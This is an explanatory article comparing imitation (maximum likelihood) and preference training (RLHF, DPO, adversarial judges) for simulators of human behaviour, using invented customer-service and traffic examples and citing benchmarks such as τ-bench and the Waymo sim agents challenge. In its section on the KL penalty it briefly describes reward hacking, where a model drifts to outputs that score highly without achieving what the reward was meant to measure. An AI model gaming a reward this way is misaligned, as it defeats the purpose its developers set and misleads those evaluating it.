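# Imitation and preference objectives in training simulators of human behaviour

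## What is a simulator of human behaviour, and how can it be trained?

A simulator of human behaviour is a model, trained or just prompted, that produces what a person might say or do in a given situation, such as the next message in a chat, the next few seconds of driving, or the next action of a character in a virtual room. Most recent simulators of speech are large language models (LLMs), programs that assign a probability to every possible next piece of a text and write by drawing from those probabilities. Developers train simulators in two main ways, which can produce quite different simulated people. Imitation training raises the probability the model assigns to recorded human behaviour. Preference training raises the score a judge gives the model's own outputs.

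A shop that wants to test a support chatbot before customers use it can have a simulator play the customer. In this example, the chatbot has just asked for the order number of a faulty kettle. The three replies here are invented for illustration.

| Source of the reply | Reply |
|---|---|
| The real customer | "dont have it. its the blue one" |
| A simulator trained by imitation | "not sure, got it like 2 weeks ago" |
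| A simulator trained on a judge's approval | "Of course! I'm afraid I don't have the order number to hand, but I ordered the blue 1.7-litre kettle on 3 March under the name Anna Reed. Thank you so much for your help!" |

The imitation-trained reply differs from what the customer wrote, but it is the kind of thing customers do write. The judge-approved reply is clearer and more polite, which makes it much easier for the chatbot to handle. That is a problem if the aim was to test how the chatbot handles customers.

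### What people use simulators for

Tests of this kind are common, and *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used one, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the support agent cannot see. One instruction describes a woman who wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and who is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent passes if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, that adds telecom support, where the simulated customer can also use tools.

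Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks as the simulators. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". OpenAI's GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it had unfortunately forgotten the order ID. Overall, 29.0% of human turns had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, and 15.3% of human turns contained a politeness marker, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The participants were crowd workers acting out a written role, so these figures may not hold exactly for real customers. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which used the same benchmark, also found that simulated users were unreliable proxies for people.

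The other large use is in developing self-driving cars. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars have driven nearly 200 million autonomous miles on real roads and billions in virtual worlds. A virtual road needs other road users who react to the car. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, point out that replayed recordings make human drivers look far too aggressive, because a replayed car follows its recorded path whatever happens in front of it. Simulated drivers that follow hand-written rules have the opposite problem and give way too readily.

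Simulators can also be used to study people and to train assistants, which can practise on them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, name the social sciences among the fields that could benefit. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, add recommendation systems, education and user-interface testing.

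### Imitation: maximum likelihood on demonstrations

A demonstration is a recorded piece of real human behaviour that serves as a training target. Write $x$ for the situation (the conversation so far, plus whatever the simulator has been told about the person) and $y$ for what the person then said or did. A simulator is a probability distribution $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The imitation objective picks the $\theta$ that makes the $N$ demonstrations as probable as possible:

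$$\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. For language models, it usually takes the form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains an existing model on example outputs. The log probability of a reply is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens (words or fragments of words), so SFT trains the model to predict the next token of what the person wrote.

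Models trained on chat logs usually learn to write the assistant's half of a conversation. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to write the user's half, using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Their 343,951 training conversations yielded just over a million examples. One example from each conversation has a special end marker as its target, so that the model learns when people stop. Each example also includes a short summary of what the user wanted, which lets a tester steer the simulator towards a chosen task. Naous and colleagues found that it was better to start from a base model, which is trained only to predict text, than from an instruction-tuned model, which has had further training to follow instructions and be a helpful assistant.

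They measured the fit by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, where lower is better. On a separate collection of conversations not used in training, perplexity fell from 40.86 for the base model to 7.42 after training. Loosely, the model's uncertainty fell from the equivalent of about forty equally likely next tokens to about seven.

Researchers can also use likelihood to grade a simulator after training, however it was built. Montali and colleagues give each entrant 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and have it simulate the next 8 seconds many times. They can't compute the exact likelihood of a whole traffic scene, so they build histograms from the simulated runs and check how probable the recorded future is under them. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) still uses this test, with 32 runs per scene.

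The imitation objective has no term for quality, so a typo in the logs is as good a target as a well-made sentence. A simulator that fitted the logs perfectly would make typos as often as people do in the logs.

### Preference: comparisons, a reward model and a penalty

The preference objective needs a judge, a person or language model that scores or compares outputs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It normally starts with a model that has already been through SFT. For each situation $x$, this model writes two replies, and the judge picks one, $y_w$, over the other, $y_l$.

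A pile of such choices records which reply won but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns the choices into scores. It assumes that every reply has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

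Equal scores give each reply a probability of 0.5. A reply that scores one point higher than the other has a probability of 0.73, and one that scores two points higher has a probability of 0.88. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change them.

A reward model is a network that learns to output these scores, and so to predict which output the judge would prefer. Its training minimises

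$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, here over the collected comparisons. This too is maximum likelihood, but the data are now the judge's choices. Human behaviour enters only so far as the judge had it in mind.

In the last stage the simulator writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts probability towards whatever scored well. The objective is

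$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training, and the second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises moving away from $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it was trained on, so a simulator that moves too far from $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ may produce replies that score highly without achieving what the reward was meant to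 measure, which is known as reward hacking. Second, the penalty preserves variety, since a model trained only to maximise reward can end up concentrating its outputs on a few typical responses, which is called mode collapse.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of the separate reward model. They start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution for any given reward:

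$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible reply, which is hopeless in practice. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is the same for both replies to the same situation, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference of their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that mentions nothing but the simulator, its starting point and the judge's choices:

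$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with the largest updates coming from pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says that DPO is simpler to implement and more stable to train because it needs no reinforcement learning. DPO learns from the same comparisons as RLHF, so if the judge prefers polite customers, either method will train the simulator to produce them.

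### Three targets

"Realistic" can mean at least three things, and a simulator may achieve one while missing the others.

A simulator may have to reproduce one person's actual reply. A similarity reward scores how closely an output matches the content of that reply, which can give odd results. In the invented kettle example, the real customer conveyed that the order number was missing and that the kettle was blue. The gushing reply contains both facts, so it can score higher than "not sure, got it like 2 weeks ago", which contains only one. Wang and colleagues tested a scorer that subtracts points for added material, but they have a more basic objection to matching a single reply, because the same person in the same situation could have said many different things and the log holds only one of them.

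A different aim is distributional fidelity, the degree to which the spread of simulated behaviour, including rare behaviour, matches the spread in real people. It has to be judged over many replies, using facts such as the share of human turns that are very short, which was 29.0% in the customer-service study. Montali and colleagues similarly define realism in traffic as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. The imitation objective also encourages distributional fidelity. Each demonstration is one person's actual reply, but the objective sums over many demonstrations, and the model can do well on the sum only by spreading its probability roughly as people spread their behaviour.

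A simulator can also be trained with an indistinguishability reward, which scores how hard it is to tell its output from the real person's. Wang and colleagues give a language model judge the person's earlier messages, the real reply and a generated one, and have it rate from 1 to 7 which reply the person wrote. The more strongly the rating favours the generated reply, the higher the reward, up to a cap. They also give people a similar choice and report the win rate, which is the share of paired comparisons in which people pick the model's output over the real person's. A win rate of 0.5 means they pick each equally often.

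A simulator with perfect distributional fidelity in every situation would score 0.5, because its replies would be indistinguishable from real ones. But a score of 0.5 does not imply distributional fidelity. A simulator that made every kettle owner reply "not sure, got it like 2 weeks ago" might pass for human in each separate comparison and would still be useless as a model of customers in general.

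The right target depends on who is being simulated. Ni and colleagues classify simulators by whether they represent an average member of the population, a type of person defined by traits such as age or interests, or a single individual known from their own history. A shop testing its chatbot mostly needs a simulator that captures how behaviour varies across its customers, while a simulator of one particular customer has to match that customer's record.

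### Two questions for a judge

The effect of preference training depends on what the judge is asked. Some judges are asked which output is better, while others are asked for a realism judgement, meaning which behaviour looks more like a real person's. Given the two simulated kettle replies, a judge would probably pick the polite one as better and the vague one as more likely to come from a customer. The same training algorithm would therefore push the simulator in opposite directions under the two questions.

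Suppose half of all people believe some misconception. Rafailov and colleagues argue that an assistant should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers. A simulator of the public, however, should assert it half the time. Training an assistant on judgements of helpfulness therefore selects against some of what a simulator needs.

Studies judge realism in different ways. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023) asked human labellers to pick the most realistic of five simulated versions of the same traffic scene. If none looked realistic, the recorded scene counted as the winner. The labellers relied on their own sense of how people drive, whereas the judge used by Wang and colleagues is given both the real reply and the imitation and has to tell them apart.

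That judge is a language model, as many now are, mainly because training requires so many judgements. Wang and colleagues generate four candidate replies per training example and go through the data three times, so every thousand examples require 12,000 judgements, each made after reading someone's message history. They reserved human judges for the final test, where 360 participants made 600 judgements for each combination of model and dataset. A language model can also score a reply as soon as the simulator writes it, so the score can serve directly as the reward, without first training a reward model.

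Ni and colleagues still call human evaluation the gold standard and warn that a language model's judgments depend on the wording of its prompt and on its own biases. A language model can also misjudge human-likeness. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the survey that their participants had answered, it rated the support agent as more human-like than the participants did, by 55% of the length of the scale.

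## Why do imitation and preference training lead to different simulators?

Imitation and preference training would produce different simulators even if the judge made no mistakes, unlike GPT-5.1 in that survey. The imitation objective is optimal when the simulator's replies have the same distribution as human replies, while the preference objective, without a penalty, is optimal when every reply is the judge's favourite.

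### What maximum likelihood aims at

Write $h(y \mid x)$ for the human distribution, meaning the share of people who would reply $y$ in situation $x$. With enough demonstrations, the average log probability that the simulator assigns to them approaches an average over $h$, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim h}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = -H(h) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h \,\|\, p_\theta\big)$$

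The entropy $H(h)$ measures how varied human replies are, and training can't change it. So raising the likelihood is the same as lowering the KL divergence from people to the simulator, which reaches zero only when $p_\theta = h$. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, use this equivalence to argue that base models should be good at simulating people, provided the training text represents those people. The model must also be flexible enough to match $h$.

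KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h \,\|\, p_\theta)$ averages $\log(h/p_\theta)$ over what people really do, so a real behaviour that the simulator almost never produces adds a lot to the divergence. Suppose that when the chatbot asks for an order number, 50% of customers give a terse answer, 30% ask a follow-up question and 20% are rude. (All figures in this example are invented.) A simulator that is rude only 1% of the time, with the other two replies in the right proportion, has a divergence of 0.43 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). A simulator that gets all three replies in the right proportion but spends 20% of its probability on gibberish has a divergence of only 0.22 nats. If the first simulator's share of rude replies fell towards zero, its divergence would grow without limit.

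Kang and colleagues call the first kind of error a recall failure, because the model fails to cover some of what people write, and the second a precision failure. Maximum likelihood mainly penalises recall failures. This suits user simulation because, according to Kang and colleagues, a simulator needs to produce ambiguous, resistant and off-task turns as well as cooperative ones.

Minimising the divergence in this direction requires samples from the target distribution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls this requirement intractable in its own setting, training models to reason, where a reward defines the target distribution. Developers of human simulators, however, can get these samples from logs of real conversations.

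### What a fixed judge aims at

Now suppose a judge scores the three replies by how much they help the chatbot. The terse answer gets 0, the follow-up question 1 and the rude reply −1. The simulator's expected reward is

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

which is linear in the simulator's probabilities. A simulator that matched people exactly would earn 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.1. Moving one percentage point of probability from terse answers to follow-up questions adds 0.01, however common follow-up questions already are. There are no diminishing returns, so the optimum is a simulator that asks a follow-up question every time and earns 1.

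Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make this argument for language models in general. A model that fully maximises reward gives zero probability to every output below the top score, though it may mix outputs that tie for it. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. They concede that there is a case for caring only about the single best output in tasks such as translation, but that case doesn't apply to simulating a population, where the range of responses matters.

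*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training reaches this point. Under idealised learning dynamics, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a rate proportional to the difference in their rewards, so the ratio grows exponentially as long as training continues. Careful imitation training beforehand doesn't change the end point, because the unpenalised objective makes no reference to the starting model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

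The KL penalty brings the starting model back in. Some rearrangement shows what the penalised objective does:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*)$$

Here $p^* = p_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}/Z$, the solution that DPO also relies on. Since $\beta \log Z$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, the simulator does best by becoming $p^*$, which makes the last divergence zero. This optimum is the starting model with each reply reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

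Suppose imitation training works perfectly, so the starting model's distribution equals the human one, and preference training then runs to its optimum with $\beta = 0.5$.

| Reply | Share among people | Reward | Weight $e^{r/\beta}$ | Share × weight | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse answer | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.18 |
| Follow-up question | 0.30 | 1 | 7.39 | 2.217 | 0.81 |
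| Rude reply | 0.20 | −1 | 0.14 | 0.027 | 0.01 |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 2.744. The divergence from the human distribution, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h \,\|\, p^*)$, has risen from zero to 0.81 nats, so the simulator now gives real replies, on geometric average, less than half their earlier probability.

The size of this effect depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, 11% of replies would still be rude, whereas with $\beta = 0.1$, about one in 700 million would be.

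Recent papers differ on whether a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that it does, on the grounds that the penalised optimum gives every response the starting model could produce a probability above zero. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) starts from the same formula and shows that nearly all the probability ends up on the best-scoring option once its lead is large compared with $\beta$. Both results are correct, but the first still holds when a behaviour appears only once in 700 million replies, which is too rare for any tester to see. Only the second helps someone choose $\beta$. Applied to the three replies, its bound implies that any $\beta$ below about 0.18 gives the follow-up question at least 99% of the probability.

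Developers do use small values of $\beta$. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a simulator of everyday conversation with $\beta = 0.001$ and rewards between 0 and 2. At the exact optimum, a reward advantage of 0.01 would multiply a reply's probability relative to another's by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A training run of ordinary length may not get close to that optimum, but, as expected, the judge's scores rose while the likelihood of real replies fell.

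### What a tester loses when rude customers vanish

Suppose the shop's chatbot resolves 90% of conversations with terse customers, 95% with customers who ask follow-up questions and 40% with rude ones. Its overall success rate would be 93.5% with the simulator in the table but 81.5% with real customers, so it would fail almost three times as often after launch as it did in testing.

The simulator is also a poor guide to improving the chatbot. If a new version doubled the success rate with rude customers to 80%, the overall rate would rise by 8 percentage points with real customers but by only 0.4 with simulated ones. The developers might well mistake such a small rise for noise and drop the change.

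If a fifth of real customers are rude, 200 real conversations would contain forty rude ones, but 200 simulated conversations would contain about two. A tester who knew the real rate could correct for this by counting each simulated rude conversation about twenty times, but a fifth of the final score would then depend on two conversations. If the simulator is never rude, this correction is impossible because there are no rude conversations to count.

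In the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent also did better with simulated customers than with people. The simulators had many other faults, so the lack of rude simulated customers may explain little of that gap.

### When likelihood makes the mistake

Imitation can also produce behaviour that any judge would reject. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, give the example of a racing driver who sometimes steers left around an obstacle and sometimes right. If the obstacle is at position 0 and drivers pass it at −1 or +1 equally often, a single Gaussian (bell curve) fitted to these positions by maximum likelihood has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulator's most likely path therefore runs straight into the obstacle, although no recorded driver went there. If the obstacle extends 0.5 to either side, 38% of simulated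 drivers hit it.

The asymmetry of the KL divergence explains the result. A narrow curve centred on +1 would give almost no probability to drivers who pass on the left, which the divergence penalises heavily. A wide curve over the obstacle covers both groups and incurs only a modest penalty for the crashes. Anyone comparing recordings of real and simulated drivers would notice these crashes immediately, so a judge's feedback would be useful for training this simulator.

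What the simulator learns depends on its form. If it has to remain a single bell curve, it scores best with the judge by moving to one side. Every simulated driver then passes on the right, say, which looks fine in any one recording even though it is wrong for half the drivers. Ke and colleagues found the same pattern in a small test that they could compute exactly. The expert chose action *a* or *b* equally often and never *c*. The learner could always choose *a*, always choose *b*, or mix all three actions. The mixed policy minimised $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h \,\|\, p_\theta)$, the divergence that maximum likelihood uses, even though it sometimes chose *c*. With the two distributions swapped, the best policy was to choose the same one of the expert's actions every time.

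The rearranged objective shows that penalised preference training minimises a divergence of this swapped kind, with $p^*$ as the target. A simulator too simple to represent $p^*$ may therefore drop some behaviours, in addition to the reweighting. Ke and colleagues count sticking to one option as an advantage because a robot only has to get past the obstacle, but a traffic simulator has to produce some drivers who pass on each side.

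A more flexible simulator avoids this problem. If the developer fits two bell curves instead of one, maximum likelihood puts one on each side, and the simulator produces no crashes for the judge to penalize. Language models assign a separate probability to every possible next token, so they can represent "left" and "right" without producing something in between. This failure is therefore mainly a danger for simulators that output positions and speeds.

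With a flexible simulator, preference training can also remove most crashes without favouring left or right. Suppose we start from the bad bell curve, give each crash a reward of −1 and everything else 0, and keep $\beta = 0.5$ as before. The reweighting then cuts crashes from 38% to 8% and leaves left and right equally common.

The same training made the simulated customers worse and the simulated drivers better, and the formula for $p^*$ shows why. The change in the divergence from the human distribution is

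$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h \,\|\, p^*) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log \mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{h}[r]}{\beta}$$

The first term on the right is never smaller than $\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]/\beta$. By this measure, therefore, preference training can bring a simulator closer to people only if the judge gives real behaviour a higher average score than the simulator's. In the example, real drivers never crashed, so they scored 0 on average, compared with −0.38 for the simulated drivers. The simulated customers already matched the real ones, so both scored 0.1 and training could only make the match worse.

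Developers can check this before training by having the judge score a batch of real replies and a batch of simulated ones. If the real replies score higher, a sufficiently large $\beta$ guarantees some improvement at the optimum, but a small $\beta$ may still overshoot.

### Retraining the judge against the simulator

A simulator that already matches people stays where it is only if the judge gives every reply the same score. More generally, for the penalised optimum to equal the human distribution, the reward has to be

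$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{h(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

So the judge would have to give high scores to replies that the simulator produces too rarely and low scores to those it produces too often. A fixed judge that reads one reply at a time can't do this, because its score doesn't depend on how often the simulator produces that reply.

Asking such a judge about realism doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a developer prompts a language model to rate how human each reply looks and never retrains it. The expected reward is still linear, and without a penalty, the optimum is always to give the reply the judge rates most human. Showing the judge the real reply for comparison doesn't change this, because each simulated reply still has a single fixed score after averaging over the real replies people might have given.

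Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train the judge as well. Their judge is a network called the discriminator, which outputs the probability $D(y)$ that a sample is real. A second network, the generator, produces the samples and learns to fool it. In the notation used here, with the generator as the simulator, the two play the game

$$\min_{p_\theta} \max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim h}\big[\log D(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\log (1 - D(y))\big]$$

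For any given simulator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(y) = \frac{h(y)}{h(y) + p_\theta(y)}$$

This score does depend on how often the simulator produces each reply. Preference training left the simulator with shares of 0.18 for the terse answer, 0.81 for the follow-up question and 0.01 for the rude reply. The discriminator would score these replies 0.73, 0.27 and 0.95 respectively. The rude reply, which the fixed judge scored lowest, now scores highest because the simulator so rarely produces it that a rude reply almost certainly came from a real customer. That score falls as the simulator produces rude replies more often. When the simulator matches people, all three replies score 0.5, and changing how often it produces each one would not raise its average score.

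Substituting $D^*$ into the game gives the quantity that the simulator minimises:

$$-\log 4 + 2\, D_{\mathrm{JS}}(h, p_\theta), \qquad D_{\mathrm{JS}}(h, p_\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(h + p_\theta)$$

$D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so a retrained judge gives the simulator the same ideal target as maximum likelihood, even though the simulator never receives a demonstration to copy.

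*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) extended the idea to behaviour that unfolds over many steps. The discriminator receives each action together with the situation in which it was taken. Training alternates between letting the simulator act, updating the discriminator to separate the simulator's actions from the expert's, and adjusting the simulator to make them harder to separate. Apart from an optional term that encourages variety, the method minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the expert's and the simulator's distributions of situation-action pairs. These pairs include situations that result from the simulator's own actions, so the method also addresses compounding errors, in which small mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations and then to larger mistakes. *An Adversarial Imitation Click Model for Information Retrieval* (2021) applied the same approach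 to simulating which search results people click on.

Ho and Ermon tested their method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. On the humanoid, ordinary imitation never got above 60% of the expert's performance, while their method matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. Ordinary imitation needed less data on one task, Reacher. The experts were trained programs rather than people, and the score measured how well the learner did the task, so these results provide little evidence about whether adversarial training reproduces the spread of human behaviour.

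This calls for caution because the proof by Goodfellow and colleagues assumes unlimited model capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every round. They also warn that a generator trained too long without an update to the discriminator can lose its variety. A discriminator that isn't updated is again a fixed judge, so if the developer froze the scores of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.95 and kept training, every simulated customer would end up rude.

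Jensen-Shannon divergence also penalises a simulator less for leaving out rare behaviour. A simulator that dropped rude replies and kept the rest in proportion would be infinitely far from people by the measure that maximum likelihood uses, but its Jensen-Shannon divergence would be only 0.07 nats, out of a possible 0.69. Retraining the judge doesn't help a simulator that is too simple to represent what people do. In the exact test by Ke and colleagues, minimising Jensen-Shannon divergence led to the same mixed policy as maximum likelihood, including the action that the expert never took.

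### Do the usual objections to likelihood apply to simulators?

Preference training became popular because likelihood is a poor measure of quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the posters' own summaries as demonstrations. Labellers preferred a supervised model's summary to the poster's 43% of the time. For a model a tenth of that size, trained on labellers' preferences, the figure was 61%.

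A summariser succeeds if judges prefer its summaries to human-written ones, but the same result would be a warning sign for a simulator of Reddit users. If judges can reliably pick out the simulated text as the better one, it differs from what users write.

Stiennon and colleagues gave three reasons why training a model to raise the likelihood of human text doesn't produce the best text. Some of these reasons apply more strongly to simulators than others do.

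One reason is that the likelihood objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as making up facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. This also applies to simulators, because no trained model fits the data exactly and the objective doesn't direct its errors to harmless places. If a simulated car is 30 centimetres off its usual line, that is a minor inaccuracy on an empty road, but beside a parked lorry it causes a crash that didn't happen in the data. However, different errors are important in a simulator. A customer who confidently gives the wrong order number may be making things up, but real customers do that too, so it would only be an error if simulated customers did it much more or less often. A judge asked about quality would penalise every instance.

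The imitation objective also rewards the model for giving probability to all demonstrations, including poor ones. This is mostly not a problem when the goal is realism, because rudeness and late braking are part of the behaviour the simulator should reproduce. Records that don't show the intended people at all, such as messages written by bots or positions garbled by a faulty sensor, are still a problem, but developers can remove them before training without asking a judge which behaviour is better.

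Stiennon and colleagues remark that imitating human driving may be much less safe than driving to satisfy human preferences. That is a good reason to train the car that carries passengers on preferences, but the simulated drivers around it need to be as careless as real drivers, or the test will be too easy.

How people draw outputs from the model also matters. In their final evaluations, Stiennon and colleagues always took the most probable next token, because it gave better summaries than random sampling. A simulator used this way would give the same reply every time in the same situation. If we treat each reply in the three-reply example as a single choice, a perfectly trained simulator would be terse with every chatbot and would never ask questions or be rude. To get the benefit of imitation training, a tester has to sample at random from the model's learned probabilities.

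Their remaining reason is that the model can drift in use. During training it always continues text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own, and its quality can fall as that text becomes less like the human text it was trained on. This objection applies fully to simulators, and probably more strongly than to summaries, because those summaries were under 48 tokens long, while a simulated customer may have to keep up a conversation for many turns, each of which builds on what the simulator has already said.

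## What goes wrong when a simulator is trained only on demonstrations?

The drift that Stiennon and colleagues describe is a form of compounding error. One mistake takes the simulator into situations the demonstrations don't cover, where it is more likely to make further mistakes.

### How errors compound

Suppose a simulated driver makes $T$ decisions in a row and pays one point for each decision that no real driver would make. Let $\varepsilon$ be its average chance of such a mistake per decision, measured in situations from the demonstrations. Imitation training gives no guarantee about what happens after a first mistake, so in the worst case every later decision is a mistake too. If the chance is the same at every step, the expected cost is at most

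$$\varepsilon\,\big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 decisions, the average loss is about 5 points out of a possible 100. It can be higher if most of the risk falls at the start. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 decisions allows a 10% chance of a mistake on the first one, which could lose all 100 points, or 10 on average. This is the worst case, since Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that imitation adds an average loss of at most $T^2\varepsilon$ over $T$ decisions with an average error rate of $\varepsilon$. Doubling the length of a simulation can therefore quadruple the loss.

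If the error rate were also 0.001 in the situations the simulator gets itself into, the expected cost would be only $T\varepsilon$, or 0.1 points. Achieving that error rate requires training on those situations. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposes a method called DAgger, which lets the learner act, asks an expert what they would do in each situation it reached, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. The paper proves that this eventually produces a learner with a low error rate in the situations it reaches, provided the model is flexible enough. The number of rounds needed grows at least in proportion to $T$.

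The figure of 0.1 counts only the mistakes themselves. If a mistake has lasting consequences, such as a crash that blocks the road for the rest of the run, it adds more to the total loss, and in the worst case the bound is again $T^2\varepsilon$.

### Training on the simulator's own rollouts

DAgger needs an expert who can say what they would do in new situations, but nobody can ask a recorded driver what they would have done half a metre further to the left. In *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024) consider it infeasible to ask human experts at the scale traffic simulation requires, so they construct the answers from the recordings.

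One method fine-tunes SMART, a traffic model that works much like a language model. Every half second, SMART picks each road user's next movement from a vocabulary of 2,048 short movements, so an 8-second simulation takes 16 decisions per road user. After ordinary imitation training, the model is fine-tuned on rollouts, which are runs that continue from its own choices. At each step, the training target is whichever of the 2,048 movements would end closest to the next recorded position. The road user makes whichever of the model's 32 most likely movements would end closest to that position, which may be a different one, and the next step starts from there. The model is therefore trained on positions that its own choices could lead to, and it learns how to get back to the recorded path.

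Zhang and colleagues call this method CAT-K, for "closest among top K", with K usually set to 32. Setting K to the whole vocabulary would give ordinary imitation, because the car would always follow the recording as closely as the vocabulary allows. If K were 1, the car would always make the model's most probable movement, even when that took it away from the recording.

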